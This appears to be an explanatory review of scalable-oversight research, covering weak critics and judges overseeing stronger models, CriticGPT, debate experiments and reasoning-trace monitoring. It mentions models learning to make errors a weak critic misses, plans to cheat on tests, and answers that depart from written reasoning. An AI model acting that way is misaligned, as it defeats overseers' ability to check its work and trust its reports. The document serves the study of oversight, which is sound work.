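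Weak critics may struggle to oversee stronger models, which make fewer of the errors that weak critics can find. This is one reason catch rates fall as generators improve. Small critics also accept more flawed proofs than frontier critics do. The faulty step in a research proof may be a lemma that the critic cannot judge. Training can make this worse, because a model rewarded for solutions the critic accepts may learn to make errors the critic misses. A critic's vague suggestion to look again won't help if the stronger model can't find the error either.

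These arguments may hold for different errors. Much depends on whether somebody can turn the error into a claim small enough for the weaker party to check. The table shows what the weaker party has to do under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the weaker party does | What it must be able to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Accepts or rejects the whole solution | Notice an error unaided | It accepts an error it can't recognise |
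| Critique by the weaker party | Suggests what the stronger model should check | Give advice that helps more often than it misleads | The stronger model follows bad advice or ignores good advice |
| Critique by a stronger model | Decides whether the critic's objections are right | Check a specific claim | It believes an invented fault, or the critic never mentions the real one |
| Debate | Hears a stronger model defend the solution and another challenge it | Check the disputed claims and resist persuasive false ones | It sides with the better advocate |

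### Critics as assistants to people

In an early OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model both to summarise an aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. People then looked for flaws in summaries, either unaided or with eight critiques from the model. In some summaries, the human writers had planted a flaw and tried to make it hard to detect. People found these flaws 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them.

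The suggestions could have led people to accept false objections, so the writers of the misleading summaries judged whether each objection was valid. About the same share of objections was valid with help (71%) as without (73%), and the number of valid objections per summary rose from 0.62 without help to 0.96 with it. Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but they also became better at criticising their own work. This is encouraging for models that check themselves but less so for weak critics, because smaller critics gave helpful critiques less often in tests that paired critics with summary writers of other sizes. The models may also have detected flaws that they didn't explain. Each model could score a summary without giving reasons, and choosing between two summaries by this score gave better results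 than choosing by the written critiques. This gap did not clearly shrink as models grew. A person who relies on critiques may therefore miss a flaw that the model could detect.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code by training CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, so that the errors were known. The team asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the team used the ratings for reinforcement learning.

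Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. Those bugs were easier to find than the inserted ones because people had already caught them once.

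The critics also reported far more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Critics that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include a real bug. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When it flagged a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Some of this difference comes from which answers CriticGPT flagged, and that selection is useful in itself, but the critiques may also have swayed the reviewers.

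The same paper reports a negative result in a setting closer to overseeing a stronger model. The team sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard programming problems and paired solutions that passed the tests with ones that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution in each pair and couldn't run the code. Seeing one critique of each solution did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little compute compared with the many samples needed to produce the solutions. They used an early critic and did not test whether more compute would help.

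### Code review in everyday use

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can read a whole code repository and run programs. These abilities helped it catch more serious issues and raise fewer false alarms. Its comments led to a code change 46% of the time when the code under review was written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% of the time when it was written by people.

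The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex changes. The reviewer found a smaller share of known issues in Codex's code than in human code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as it used less compute. People had confirmed all of the known issues, so this test can't measure how often the reviewer misses errors that people also miss.

A human supervisor has to spend time checking each comment. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

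P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5. The comment is worth checking if it has more than a 23% chance of being right. If checking takes 40 minutes, that threshold rises to 69%. A critic of a stronger model's work may therefore have to be more accurate to be useful, because its objections are likely to take longer to check.

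### Weak judges and the capability gap

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges so they could vary the gap in capability between the judge and the models whose arguments it read. Gemini Pro 1.5 supplied the arguments, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The judges answered two-option questions from nine sets, 128 from each.

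In a debate, two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for opposite answers. In a consultancy, one copy argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy on all three types of task.

The comparison with a judge working alone was less favourable to debate. On three question sets where only the debaters could read the article behind the questions, debate helped every judge except Gemma, but judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. On text questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and the other two judges did worse. In this experiment, debate helped more when the judge lacked information than when it lacked ability.

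Kenton and colleagues also examined cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen on its own. On the text questions without hidden articles, that answer was right 84% of the time, so a judge that always agreed would have been 84% accurate while catching no errors. The real judges were not far from this, since they were about equally likely to be convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones.

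Stronger debaters raised judges' accuracy slightly, mainly on questions about articles the judges couldn't see. The models are now old, and none were trained for debate, so the results are weak evidence of how trained debaters and judges would perform.

Other researchers have studied how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues (2025) that treats this chance as a function of the difference in capability between the overseer and a potentially misaligned model. The Elo scale, which McAleese and colleagues used to compare critiques, gives a simple picture of such a relationship, though it is not Engels and colleagues' fitted curve. If the overseer's rating is D points lower than the model's, its chance of winning a contest is

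1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

This gives 50% for equal ratings, 24% for a gap of 200 points and 9% for a gap of 400. The ratings would have to measure skill at the oversight task, not general ability. Giving the overseer a specific claim to check could therefore narrow the gap without improving its general ability.

### Training a strong model with weak critiques

Jin and colleagues reverse the usual roles by having the weaker model write the critiques. The stronger model drafts an answer, then revises it after reading the critique. The table gives their results as percentages. The last two columns compare coverage at the same number of outputs from the strong model, counting both drafts and revisions.

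| Test | Strong and weak model | One answer, unrevised | One answer, revised | Coverage, 16 unrevised answers | Coverage, 8 revised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Phi-4-14B and Phi-4-mini | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Phi-4-14B and Phi-4-mini | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 88.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (mathematics) | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 85.0 |

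The gain is large only on IFEval. On AIME it is two of 60 problems for a single answer, and it disappears when both methods use the same number of outputs.

The critiques may also explain only part of the improvement. Where the team could find critiques that had previously turned a correct answer into a wrong one, it reused them. On IFEval, 16 answers revised with these critiques still reached 88.0% coverage, about ten points more than 16 unrevised answers. Much of that gain may therefore come from revising at all, but the team didn't test revision without a critique. On GPQA Diamond, the harmful critiques eliminated the gain, so their content mattered more there.

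The team then trained the strong model to do without the critiques:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model criticises each one.
2. The strong model revises each answer using the critique.
3. A filter keeps the critique if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness.
4. Training makes the strong model's word choices without the critique more like those it makes when it can see the critique.

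The filter depends on knowing whether the revised answer is correct, which a weak supervisor can't reliably judge. The paper doesn't state where the correctness labels come from, although the science questions are multiple-choice and have an answer key.

Suppose the weak critic always writes "check your reasoning", and this has no effect on the strong model, whose revised answers are right 40% of the time anyway. The correctness check would still pass 40 of every 100 critiques, though none of them helped. It doesn't require the first answer to be wrong, so a critique can pass without correcting anything. The usefulness check could remove such critiques, but only if whoever applies it can recognise useful advice.

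The correctness labels only select examples, and the strong model learns from how each critique changes its own word choices. But without the labels, misleading critiques would enter the training set more often. A study could isolate the weak critic's contribution by training another model with the same correctness check but generic critiques. Jin and colleagues report no such comparison.

The training results are also mixed. With Qwen3-4B as the strong model and Qwen3-1.7B as the critic, average accuracy on 121 held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% in the best of ten rounds, but fell to 39.3% after the last. Picking the best round on the same questions exaggerates the gain. On IFEval, Phi-4-14B rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and finished at about that level. The evidence for the method is therefore stronger for following instructions than for reasoning, and neither result shows that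 it works without correctness labels.

### When debate helps a weak judge

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate with newer models on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of logic puzzles about coloured grids. A stronger model proposed an answer and defended it. In the debate condition, a second copy of that model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

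The table shows the gain in macro-F1 from debate compared with hearing only the proposer. Macro-F1 here is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying correct answers and one for identifying wrong ones. The last column shows how often the judge had done its own checking in debates where it reached the right verdict.

| Task | Debater and judge | Share each solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking |
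|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 14.0 points | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 14.0 points | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 15.7 points | 100% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points | 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | 68% and 59% | 1.4 points | 31% |

Debate helped the Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini judges mainly by making them reject more wrong answers. Opus 4.5 tended to be too strict without debate, and its largest improvement was in accepting correct answers.

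One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, when every node except the root is a child of the root. The proposed program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge worked through the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a counterexample with three nodes, where the total must be at least 5 but the program allowed 3. The judge rejected the program after confirming this bound, without having to solve the problem itself.

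In a failed debate, gpt-oss-120b correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, wrote a table of checks that included a special case for n = 0, which the program did not have, and confidently dismissed the objection.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge is above a capability threshold. That threshold can't simply be the ability to solve the task, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles and still benefited from debate. The results fit two conditions better: the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In both pairs where debate failed, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken. The experiment had only five pairs, too few to separate these conditions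 or locate a threshold.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. With a simpler judging prompt, the gain for the first Qwen pair shrank but remained statistically significant. Part of the initial gain came from the original prompt, which made the judge do unusually badly without a critic.

Longer debates added no measurable benefit. For the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first statement agreed 94–99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. A developer can therefore start with one independent critique, which takes less compute. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which the experiment didn't test.

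Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers measure whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge before relying on debate, then read debates to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The first test needs labelled answers, so a developer would have to run it on similar tasks with known answers if nobody can grade the actual work. It is unknown whether the results carry over. In the team's pilot debates on mathematics, correct answers often rested on illogical steps, so a judge could confirm a valid objection to a step and still be wrong to reject the answer.

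### Reading the reasoning as a safeguard

A supervisor who can't judge a strong model's answer may still be able to read its reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Trębacz and colleagues treat this monitoring as one layer of defence among several. It works only if the trace shows the relevant error or intention, and a model's answer can depart from its written reasoning, as in the silent corrections described earlier. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. A developer who finds nothing wrong in a trace should therefore still check the work.
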